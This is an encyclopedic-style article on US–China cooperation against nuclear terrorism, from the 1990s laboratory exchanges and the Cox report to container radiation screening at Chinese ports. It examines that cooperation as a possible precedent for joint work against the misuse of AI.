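# US–China nuclear security cooperation against terrorism as a precedent for AI

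## What nuclear security means and who took part

Nuclear security cooperation between the United States and China consisted of joint programmes to keep nuclear material away from terrorists and smugglers. Most of them began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American and Chinese officials screened shipping containers at Chinese ports, built a training centre in Beijing and removed bomb-grade uranium from small research reactors that China had supplied to other countries. They continued this work while their governments quarrelled over trade, the South China Sea and North Korea. Official work dwindled after 2018, and by 2026 little remained beyond unofficial talks between experts.

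Both governments now face a problem in artificial intelligence that looks similar. A terrorist group or a criminal gang could use a capable AI system for a cyberattack or to work on a biological weapon, and neither country would gain from that. The two rivals once cooperated to prevent a third party from misusing a dangerous technology, which raises the question of whether they can do so again with AI. Their nuclear cooperation survived the rivalry for a while, but the official part of it then lapsed. That makes the precedent less encouraging, and it should be examined more closely before anyone relies on it.

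### Why the material is the hard part

A group that wanted to set off a nuclear explosion would need either a finished weapon or enough fissile material to build one. Fissile materials can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Friess, Kütt and colleagues describe them as essential to every type of nuclear explosive in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Armed forces guard finished weapons closely, and no known terrorist group could make fissile material itself. That leaves stealing or buying material that a state has already made.

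Bomb-usable uranium is hard to make because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the atom) that a bomb needs. Raising that share, called enrichment, means separating atoms that are chemically almost identical. Enrichment is the main barrier to making bomb-usable uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Enriched uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and specialists call it bomb-grade at about 90 percent.

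Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant must then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) raises more concern about terrorism than plutonium does, because a crude uranium weapon is easier to design and because HEU gives off little radiation for a detector to pick up.

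*Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), an audit the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for members of Congress, gives the usual figures for how much material a group would need. As little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kilograms of plutonium, small enough to hide in a shipping container, could go into an improvised nuclear device. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear agency in Vienna, uses nearly the same thresholds in its inspections. However, the IAEA table, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made public, counts 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 contained in HEU, not the total weight of the uranium. At 90 percent enrichment that is about 28 kilograms of uranium, close to the GAO figure, but at 20 percent it is 125 kilograms. These are all planning figures, and a skilled designer could manage with less.

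*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, puts the world's stocks at about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. By GAO's figures, that is enough for roughly 50,000 uranium devices and 70,000 plutonium ones.

Much of this material is in weapons or available for them, under military guard. Civilian research reactors were easier targets. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017) explains that their designers turned to HEU because they wanted more power than the LEU fuel of the 1950s could give. Over the following decades, the nuclear-weapon states exported both the reactors and the fuel. Countries are still returning some of that fuel. In May 2026, a joint mission shipped 13 kilograms of HEU from an old research reactor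 in Venezuela to South Carolina, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026).

The Chinese-built reactors held much less. Each Miniature Neutron Source Reactor (MNSR), a research reactor of about 30 kilowatts, ran on roughly 1 kilogram of HEU. Five were operating in Africa and the Middle East when the joint effort to refuel them with LEU reached its first African site in 2017, according to journalist Richard Stone's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2017). Together, the five cores held about a fifth of GAO's quantity. Removing one is worthwhile because its HEU could contribute to a bomb, although one core is not enough to make one.

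A radiological "dirty bomb" is much easier to make than a nuclear weapon. It uses ordinary explosive, or some other means, to scatter radioactive material without a chain reaction. Suitable materials include cobalt-60, caesium-137 and strontium-90, which hospitals and factories around the world use every day. The experts GAO consulted expected such an attack to cause a limited number of deaths but severe economic, psychological and social effects. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, would kill by heat, blast and radiation and spread fallout over thousands of square miles.

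To stop terrorists from building a nuclear device, governments concentrate on securing the material. HEU and plutonium are kept in known buildings with known owners, while a workshop where a few people try to assemble a weapon could be anywhere. If the owners keep hold of the material, the plot fails, whatever else the plotters have learned. Much of the comparison with AI depends on whether AI has a similar bottleneck.

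### Security, safety, safeguards and arms control

Nuclear security means preventing and detecting theft, sabotage, smuggling or other malicious use of nuclear and radioactive material. It deals with thieves, saboteurs and corrupt employees, while nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as a cooling system failure. The two can overlap. Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) covered two problems the agency faced in August 2026: the discovery of nuclear material in Syria and a drone attack on the Zaporizhzhya power plant in Ukraine. The drone attack was a hostile act that could have caused the kind of radioactive release that safety engineers work to prevent.

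Safeguards are checks on governments, meant to confirm that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors made nearly 3,000 such checks in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article on the Arabic-language news site El Balad. China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, and inspections there cover only selected facilities, under agreements that each government offered voluntarily.

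Arms control limits the weapons that states may hold or test. A ceiling on warheads would directly affect the military balance between Washington and Beijing. Better locks on a uranium store hardly affect it, which is a good part of why the two rivals could work on them together. But helping a rival secure its nuclear sites can still reveal military information. Yanliang Pan recounts in a history of the relationship for *The Foreign Service Journal* that American weapons scientists who visited Chinese nuclear sites learned details of the test tunnels, which later let the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

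### How large the threat is

The best public evidence is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states, China and the United States among them, voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has slipped out of regulatory control. The latest count, published in March 2026, has 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International gives the agency's breakdown:

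| What the IAEA concluded | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Intent undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| Not connected with trafficking or malicious use, or unlikely to be | 3,147 | 68% |

Most of the material that is lost or stolen could not fuel a nuclear explosion. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reported that only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material, a share that includes natural uranium and low-enriched uranium. The typical lost or stolen item is an industrial or medical radioactive source, which a thief may take for its scrap value. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts over the whole period, almost 55 percent of them during authorised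 transport. States reported 236 incidents in 2025 and 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reporting of older cases. The IAEA (2025) judged that three of the 147 incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

Weapon-usable material is rarer still. The IAEA (2019) listed 12 cases with HEU and 2 with plutonium among the 285 incidents of trafficking or malicious use up to the end of 2018, and Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gave the same counts a year later. Most of the seizures were of a few grams. A handful were of kilograms, most recently in 1994. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists one from May 1992, when Russian authorities seized 1.5 kilograms of HEU. When the count of HEU and plutonium cases stood at 16, an official named Hilliard told an IAEA publication that none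 had involved enough material for even a crude nuclear weapon.

American documents sometimes make nuclear trafficking sound more common than it is. GAO told Congress in 2012 that the IAEA had confirmed 2,164 incidents of "illicit trafficking" by the end of 2011. Under the classification the IAEA has used since 2016, only a small minority of its records count as trafficking, and even those include frauds in which the seller had no radioactive material.

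However, the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and a government chose to report, so nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Most worryingly, in some of the HEU and plutonium cases, the IAEA found signs that the seized grams were samples from a larger unsecured stock.

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this thin record. Graham Allison of Harvard argued in 2004 that terrorists were more likely than not to carry out a nuclear attack on America within a decade if governments did not change course. He also called such an attack preventable, because terrorists cannot make a bomb without fissile material. No attack occurred in that decade, which counts somewhat against his estimate, but governments did change course, for example through the programmes in China.

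In 2007, Michael Levi considered nuclear terrorism from a terrorist leader's point of view and found obstacles at every stage that could make the plot fail. The political scientist John Mueller listed about twenty hurdles between a group and a working device, and noted that a group with even odds of clearing each one would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success (one half multiplied by itself twenty times). The arithmetic is right, but the even odds are a guess, and the hurdles may not be independent. A corrupt insider at a storage site can get a group past several at once, and a group that fails can try again.

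The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about likelihood. Their case against inexpensive protection is weaker, because even a low chance of losing a city is worth paying to reduce, and Levi's account of the many points at which a plot can fail is a reason to add more. UN counter-terrorism officials were more worried in May 2026, saying that the threat of nuclear terrorism "has never been so high", as the Stimson Center noted. They cited the spread of drones and artificial intelligence, which affects sabotage and planning more than the supply of material. Incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term.

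### The agencies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, ran most of the American side. It maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent the spread of such weapons. Much of its expertise is in the department's national laboratories, which are large research centres. Argonne in Illinois did the calculations for new reactor cores, Sandia in New Mexico worked on protecting buildings, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, hosted Chinese specialists who were learning to analyse seized material.

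NNSA ran the Megaports Initiative, which equipped foreign ports with radiation detectors for the host country to operate. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Container Security Initiative (CSI), which posts American officers abroad to identify high-risk containers bound for the United States.

NNSA's main Chinese counterpart was the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), the government body for civil nuclear affairs. The State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs the training centre in Beijing, formally called the Center of Excellence. The China Institute of Atomic Energy led the technical work on the MNSRs. Chinese customs was NNSA's partner at the ports.

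China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, was mostly absent. It had taken part in exchanges with the American weapons laboratories in the 1990s, but by 2017 its scientists had not joined the work at the Beijing centre, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. So Americans from weapons laboratories worked largely with Chinese civilians.

Some of the contact was Track II dialogue, meaning informal talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank in Washington, arranged such talks between weapons scientists from the two countries.

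### Main events, 1994 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | American and Chinese weapons laboratories start a technical exchange programme |
| May 1999 | A US congressional committee publicly accuses China of stealing weapons secrets, and the exchanges collapse |
| September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks the United States; securing nuclear material becomes an American priority |
| January 2002 | US customs begins the Container Security Initiative |
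| 2003 | NNSA sets up the Megaports Initiative |
| 2005 | The two governments agree on radiation screening at Chinese ports |
| 2010 | National leaders hold the first of four Nuclear Security Summits |
| 2011 | The two governments agree to build the Beijing centre and to do more at the ports |
| March 2016 | The Center of Excellence opens in Beijing |
| 2016 | Leaders hold the last Nuclear Security Summit |
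| August 2017 | Ghana's HEU core returns to China after a joint team refuels the reactor with LEU |
| 2018 | Washington heavily restricts civil nuclear exports to China, and official cooperation begins to decline |
| Late 2018 | Nigeria's HEU core returns to China |
| 2023–2026 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI, including its misuse |
| 2026 | Track II dialogue is the main remnant of the nuclear security work |

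## Laboratory exchanges in the 1990s and their end in 1999

American and Chinese weapons scientists first met through basic physics. In July 1978, twelve Chinese scientists toured American laboratories, and one of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk at Los Alamos on the X-ray analysis of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people knew at the time that Yang was also close to the founders of China's bomb programme. Over the next 16 years he arranged much of the contact between that programme and Los Alamos, as Siegfried Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, saw much of this himself, and openly favours the cooperation.

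His predecessor's predecessor, Harold Agnew, agreed to return to China only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in the north-west. Yang arranged it, and in 1982 Agnew walked through the test tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, the coded electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without authority. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. Agnew thought this short-sighted, and he had a point, since a lock on a Chinese warhead would have protected Americans too.

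In 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, among them Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three of the five did intelligence work, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew it. So both sides treated these visits partly as a chance to find out what the other had.

A quieter civilian exchange had begun in 1984, with American laboratories training specialists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy in safeguards and accounting for nuclear material. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, another Energy Department laboratory. They and their colleagues set up material accounting in China, starting with its two nuclear power plants.

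### The exchange programme of 1994

After the Soviet Union broke up, Hecker worried that China's nuclear material might be as poorly protected as Russia's. He visited Beijing in March 1994 and found that safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy were lax or absent. In June he took a proposal for cooperation to the Energy Department. A month later, Robert Einhorn of the State Department formally asked for scientific exchanges with China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia wrote to the China Academy of Engineering Physics in January 1995, and the academy accepted.

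At its peak, the Arms Control Technical Exchange Program, as the Americans usually called it, paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. The United States and China each covered their own costs, whereas in Russia the United States was paying for much of the work.

Prindle, who managed Sandia's share of the programme, did not list terrorism among its objectives. Washington wanted China to join a treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. Of the three main subjects, only the control of nuclear material was nuclear security in the strict sense. The other two, export controls and test-ban verification, dealt with the conduct of states.

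The work on material ended in a joint demonstration that opened on 21 July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The two sides fitted out a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied instruments that measure material without opening its container, for example by counting neutrons that arrive almost together, which is a sign of fission. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer display that showed entries and alarms, and accounting software. The sensors detect break-ins, while the measurements reveal theft by employees who are allowed in the room. Scientists from both countries also wrote a primer on the subject in English and Chinese.

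Sandia and Los Alamos held a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, the same week the Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from the academy's headquarters in Mianyang to attend. The Americans explained how their weapons scientists help to decide which goods need a licence, review applications and train customs officers. The idea appealed to the academy, which had no such role in China, and one of its representatives concluded that "the government has to listen to us."

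Work on test-ban verification started with models of the atmosphere. When a monitoring station detects radioactive particles, analysts use these models and weather data to work out where the particles came from. Scientists from both countries began comparing their methods on sample problems in 1997.

### What each side held back and learned

A group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies approved every topic in advance. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique from Stanford University, described the precautions at Livermore. Chinese visitors stayed out of areas where classified work was done, except for the director's office, which protocol required them to see. Americans who travelled to China took their own interpreters, spoke English even if they knew Chinese, and met counterintelligence staff before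 and after the trip. In 1994 the Energy Department turned down a Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site, although Americans had already toured China's test site at Lop Nur.

China also limited what it would share. In 1996 the Americans proposed jointly analysing the seismic signals from mining blasts, so that monitors would not mistake the blasts for nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's test measurements, declined because it feared that the data would reveal the power of past Chinese tests. The fear was reasonable, because anyone who knows how the ground around a test site carries shock waves can work out the size of an explosion from distant recordings, and American visitors had already taken away rock samples for that purpose.

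The word "transparency" also caused trouble. The Americans used it to mean sharing enough information to show that a country was keeping its commitments. Nancy Hayden, a Sandia specialist who took part, told the journal *Science*, in the 2017 article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, that the Chinese recoiled when her side insisted on it, because it reminded them of the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when people had to write confessions and inform on their own families. The Cultural Revolution had also left the academy with a gap between experienced scientists over 60 and beginners under 30. The programme's planners tried to address the objection to transparency by promising that any sharing would protect secrets, and they made demonstrating this one of the aims of the joint projects.

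The Chinese participants learned methods, as well as how a weapons laboratory can organise and staff arms control work. They needed to know this because China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and its weapons scientists suddenly had to advise on verification. The Americans learned who did what in China's closed nuclear system. For instance, Prindle reported that the academy and the two institutes were competing to advise the government, and that each had ended up with its own field. The US embassy called the export workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work.

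### The Cox report

The House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, in June 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had given missile technology to China. The committee took up the nuclear laboratories only in October and had to finish by the end of the year. The White House released some of the committee's conclusions in January 1999, and the public version of the report followed on 25 May.

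The committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. It judged that China would use the information in its next generation of weapons, and that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards. It also said that exchange visits and conferences "facilitate the targeting of U.S. weapons scientists", and that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such visits against their benefits, according to passages reproduced in *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999). The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky replied in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed the risks and benefits either.

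The Stanford critique of December 1999 attacked the Cox Report's evidence. The committee's only published evidence on the W-88, the most advanced of the warheads in question, was a classified Chinese document that an agent of uncertain loyalty had handed to the CIA. If that document contained secrets, it would show that China had obtained classified information, but not where the leak was. A US intelligence panel had concluded in 1998 that it could not tell how much China owed to espionage, to published material or to its own scientists. Only about 35 of the report's 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons. Jonathan Pollack, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called the report "an unbelievable rush to judgment" in the Los Angeles Times' *Cox Report Was 'an Exercise in Amateur-Hour Paranoia'*.

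These critics were not neutral. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford chapter on the exchanges, worked on them at Livermore, and Panofsky had collaborated with Chinese physicists for decades. The critique acknowledged that the public evidence might be thin because the rest was still classified. One contributor, a retired intelligence specialist, wrote that China certainly spies and that its ambassador's denial was false.

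So there may well have been espionage, but the committee's case was weakest on whether the exchanges were a channel for it. Panofsky pointed out that the committee had not traced any particular loss to an open scientific exchange. The approved topics were so narrow that the exchanges seem an unlikely source of warhead designs. The committee's side did little to answer this. OC Weekly reported that a Republican staff member dismissed the review as the "personal conclusions and opinions of the authors". The allegations have nevertheless lasted, and NIPP, an American defence think tank, was still citing the report on stolen designs and computer codes about three decades after China's last nuclear test.

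The exchanges were already failing when the public report came out. Chinese institutions made the first cancellations, in response to American accusations. In February 1999, after the first conclusions had appeared, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that joint test-ban work would have to wait for a better time. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by Energy Department officials. Sha Zukang, the senior arms control official at China's foreign ministry, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May then damaged relations much more widely.

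Diplomats found it easier to keep working together than scientists did. Medeiros (2001) noted that American and Chinese officials met in Beijing to coordinate before the 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though their regular talks on proliferation were frozen.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In March 1999 the *New York Times* published an article suggesting that an unnamed Chinese-American scientist had enabled huge leaks from Los Alamos. Two days later, according to Democracy Now!'s *Wen Ho Lee–New York Times Apologizes*, the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born engineer who worked on computer simulations of nuclear explosions. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, 39 of which carried a life sentence, according to his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*. He spent nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial.

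The case ended on 13 September 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted that in 1994 he used an unsecured computer to copy a defence file onto a tape, and that he kept the tape knowing he was not allowed to. He swore that he had never passed the tapes to anyone or intended to. The judge sentenced him to 278 days, which he had already served, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. In return, Lee agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days about what had happened to seven tapes. In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, Freeh defended the plea bargain as the best chance of finding out what had happened to them.

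Lee had committed a serious breach of security, but his plea did not establish that he had spied for China or anyone else. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that Judge James Parker apologised to Lee for the way the executive branch had held him and said its top officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". The charge Lee admitted did not involve the exchange programme. But the case was a warning to scientists considering work with Chinese colleagues that suspicion alone could damage their careers.

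### The apology that never came

Many Chinese experts felt insulted. Hu Side, the director of the academy, had visited Los Alamos in 1994, and he wanted an apology before the programme could resume, according to Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst then working in Beijing. In the same *Science* article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, Zhao said that China also wanted the United States to acknowledge that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. This was a smaller request, because American agencies had approved every topic and already knew that the work was legal. An apology for the Cox report was harder, because a president cannot easily apologise for the findings of a bipartisan congressional committee.

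Washington sent neither. Important members of Congress opposed working with China's weapons scientists, and the executive branch was unwilling to write the letter. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, thought both governments "excessively stiff-necked". That seems fair, since neither would have lost much if Washington had written the letter or Beijing had gone without it.

The two weapons establishments do not appear to have resumed an official programme since 1999. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for one, starting with less sensitive work. In 2017, weapons scientists from the two countries were meeting only in unofficial talks. The former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz expected renewing ties with the academy to be "challenging for the next few years," and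 official cooperation of every kind then began to shrink.

The civilian track survived under an agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology that the Energy Department and China's State Planning Commission had signed in October 1997. After 2001, American officials worked under it with the China Atomic Energy Authority, the China Institute of Atomic Energy and Chinese customs. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists their joint activities, which in 2005 included another demonstration of material control in Beijing and the construction of a field for testing outdoor sensors at the laboratory that had hosted the 1998 demonstration. Its list of Chinese partners does not include the academy.

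The civilian focus of the later work looks more like a result of the two governments' quarrel over the weapons channel, and of the tasks themselves, than a plan. The documents do not show that the governments avoided the weapons laboratories to protect the new programmes from another scandal. Pregenzer, a senior scientist at Sandia, wrote only that cooperation had so far "focused on civilian applications", and she did not report any decision to keep it there. The civilian agreement was older than the scandal, and the training behind it was older still. The new tasks also suited civilian partners, since customs officers run port inspections and the China Institute of Atomic Energy knew the research reactors. Both governments did choose to leave the weapons channel closed, one by insisting on its conditions and the other by refusing them.

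Pregenzer proposed extending the cooperation to military sites, starting with an exchange of good practice on protecting warheads and weapon-usable material, because the same security principles apply there. But without the academy, the joint work could not reach the weapons complex, whose material had worried Hecker in 1994.

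## Screening containers at Chinese ports, 2002 to the present

Ports were where American and Chinese officials first worked together against nuclear terrorism after September 2001. Shipping containers worried American officials because there were so many and few were ever inspected. In 2009 the world's ports handled the equivalent of more than 432 million 20-foot containers, counting empty ones, according to GAO. Ports handled an estimated 90 percent of world trade but were monitored much less closely than airports, according to the Asian Wall Street Journal's *Containing Nuclear Threats at Shanghai Port* (2011).

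The United States brought two programmes to China. The Container Security Initiative (CSI) begins with a review of the shipping documents for US-bound containers, while the Megaports Initiative scanned as many containers as possible for radiation, whatever their destination.

### The Container Security Initiative in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Robert Bonner, the head of US Customs and Border Protection, proposed the Container Security Initiative (CSI) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Presidents George W. Bush and Jiang Zemin met in Crawford, Texas, on 25 October 2002, they agreed in principle that China would join. On 29 July 2003, Bonner and Mou Xinsheng, the head of Chinese customs, signed a declaration of principles for Shanghai and Shenzhen. Marine Link (2003) reported that the United States would send "small teams" of officers to the two ports. According to US Customs and Border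 Protection's *Shanghai Joins Container Security Initiative* (2005), Shanghai became the 36th port in the programme on 27 April 2005. Shenzhen followed in June.

Suppose a factory near Shanghai fills a container with sofas for a shop in Los Angeles. The shipping company describes the cargo in a manifest, which American officers called targeters review before the ship is loaded. They use intelligence and the Automated Targeting System, software that picks out high-risk shipments by applying rules to information from importers and other companies. Most containers raise no concern and go straight onto the ship.

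If something about the sofas looks wrong, the targeters ask Chinese customs to examine the container. Chinese officers scan it with a machine that uses X-rays or gamma rays to make a picture of the contents while the doors stay closed. A dense block of metal among the sofas would stand out. Sometimes an officer also checks for radiation with a handheld detector. If the picture leaves doubts, Chinese officers can open and search the container.

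Only Chinese customs can order an inspection at a Chinese port. The Americans may request one, but they have no police powers in Shanghai, and both governments made that clear from the start. China Daily's *Terror threat spawns co-operation* reported that Chinese officials would check the suspected cargo and that China could send its own officers to major American ports in return. If Chinese customs refused a request, US customs could still inspect the container on arrival, but by then any bomb would be in an American harbour.

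Other host countries also set limits. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2013) describes one country, which it does not name, where the law forbids sending the electronic images to anyone except the country's own customs officials. American officers therefore have to be at the port to see them. US customs also wanted its officers at some ports to look for other contraband, which required each host government's permission.

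China had a commercial reason to agree. Bonner promised that containers from CSI ports would clear American ports faster. Hong Kong, Singapore and Busan had already joined when Shanghai started, so Shanghai's exporters could lose business if their goods waited longer than their competitors'.

It is much harder to tell whether CSI made anyone safer. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2013, there was no known case of anyone moving a weapon of mass destruction in a cargo container, and Homeland Security officials thought such an attempt fairly unlikely. The lack of known cases could mean that the programme deterred smugglers or that nobody intended to try.

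GAO checked whether CSI was in the right places by applying US customs' own risk model to shipping data from 2012. Customs had chosen the first 23 ports mainly by how many containers they sent to the United States, and it had not assessed the risks at foreign ports for CSI since 2005. CSI was absent from about half of the ports that the model rated as high risk, and about a fifth of the ports where it operated were in lower-risk places. Customs officials said it was difficult to leave a port because leaving might damage relations with the host government. GAO's staff visited six countries for this review, but not China.

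### How a radiation portal monitor works

An X-ray image shows the shape and density of an object but not whether it is radioactive. American law therefore requires CSI ports to have radiation detectors as well as imaging machines, according to the text on govinfo. NNSA had promised to provide radiation detection at every CSI port through Megaports.

The main instrument is the radiation portal monitor, a pair of large panels on either side of a traffic lane. As a truck carries a container between the panels, detectors inside them count gamma rays and neutrons. Many materials give off gamma rays, which are high-energy radiation. Neutrons are stronger evidence of nuclear material, because plutonium emits them and very few ordinary goods do.

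Soil, concrete and cosmic rays produce natural background radiation, so operators set the monitor's alarm threshold above that background. If the detectors count an average of 1,000 gamma rays while a truck passes, random variation will typically change the count by about 32, the square root of the average. A threshold five times that far above the average, at about 1,160 counts, would cause a false alarm only once in a few million trucks. Lowering the threshold to 1,095 would allow the monitor to detect weaker sources, but would cause a false alarm for roughly one truck in 700. Even a well-adjusted monitor can miss a weak or shielded source.

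Most alarms come from real radiation in harmless cargo. Fertiliser, bananas and ceramic tiles all contain natural radioactive material, and a full container of them can exceed the alarm threshold. Such alarms can be frequent at a large port. Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water container port, exported almost 3.9 million loaded containers in the first ten months of 2011, or about 13,000 a day, according to China Daily's *China, US launch anti-terror pilot project* (2011).

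Suppose the monitors at such a port scan 10,000 containers a day, and 2 percent of the containers hold enough naturally radioactive goods to set off an alarm. That makes 200 false alarms a day, or 73,000 a year. If a smuggler also sent one container of nuclear material through the port each year, and the monitors always detected it, customs officers would face 73,001 alarms a year, only one of them dangerous. An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time but would miss the nuclear material. Even though the monitors work perfectly, almost every alarm is false because nuclear smuggling is so rare. Anyone screening AI requests for signs of terrorism would face the same problem.

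The portal monitor cannot tell tiles from uranium, so officers have to follow up. They can scan the container with a handheld radioisotope identification device. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the device measures and compares with a stored list. It can therefore distinguish the potassium-40 in fertiliser from caesium-137, which comes from nuclear reactors. If the result is unclear, officers can open the container or call in specialists.

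Officers check the shipping documents first, and if the documents list tiles, they usually let the container go. Customs officials at one port told GAO that they had about 200 alarms a day and took a closer look at two or three. In another country, officials had referred one container out of 17 for a second scan on the day before GAO's visit. American ports have to check every alarm with more precise equipment. If each check took 15 minutes, 200 of them would take 50 hours of work a day, so the shortcut is understandable, but it relies on documents that a smuggler has good reason to falsify.

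### From the 2005 agreement to the opening at Yangshan

On 2 September 2005, the US Department of Energy, Chinese customs and China's quarantine and inspection agency signed a first document, the *Joint Statement of Intent* (US Department of Energy, 2005). It committed them only to "explore" cooperation on monitoring high-risk containers at major Chinese ports. They were concerned about smuggling by sea because terrorists might obtain nuclear or radioactive material and might disrupt world trade. The risk to trade mattered a great deal to China, which was growing rich on exports.

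A memorandum of understanding followed in November 2005. Technical talks lasted from February 2006 to May 2007, and the two sides signed arrangements that, according to NNSA, added the practical details. China had insisted on its own equipment, so NNSA budgeted $180,000 to test Chinese-made radiation detectors in 2006 and certify them as reliable.

More than four years then passed between the end of the talks and the opening, and it is unclear why. Building a Megaport involves surveying the site, measuring its background radiation, installing the monitors and training the staff, but these steps would not obviously take that long. Politics did delay the work in another country, which stopped negotiating for nine months after American forces killed one of its citizens in Iraq. NNSA then had to start over.

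The two governments opened the Yangshan system on 7 December 2011. It had 18 sets of radiation detection equipment and a control centre, and Chinese officers operated it. NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, attended the ceremony and praised China's commitment to stopping nuclear smuggling. Lu Peijun, a deputy head of Chinese customs, spoke about terrorism but also called Megaports "an important channel for China to boost safety and facilitation" in trade.

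At the time, American politicians were complaining that China did too little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to North Korea and Iran, as the Asian Wall Street Journal pointed out. The port project went ahead anyway, with far less publicity.

Megaports could cover much more of Yangshan's traffic than CSI could. Only 17.6 percent of Yangshan's loaded export containers in those ten months of 2011 were bound for the United States. CSI did not cover the remaining 3.2 million or so, even though a terrorist could attack the United States through a port in Mexico or Canada, or could attack another country.

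### The terms that China set

China accepted Megaports on terms that differed from NNSA's usual arrangements, as GAO described them:

| | Most Megaports | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Containers scanned | Imports and exports | Exports only |
| Equipment | Supplied by the United States | Chinese-made, paid for by NNSA |
| Scanning data | Shared with an American laboratory, which analyses it every month | Not shared |

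NNSA officials said that China withheld the data because it considered the trade information proprietary. The concern was reasonable, since a record of every container that passes a monitor could show a competitor how much each port ships and when. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory used data from other countries to check that their monitors were working and to see how many alarms they raised. Without China's data, NNSA had to rely on visits and on what Chinese customs told it.

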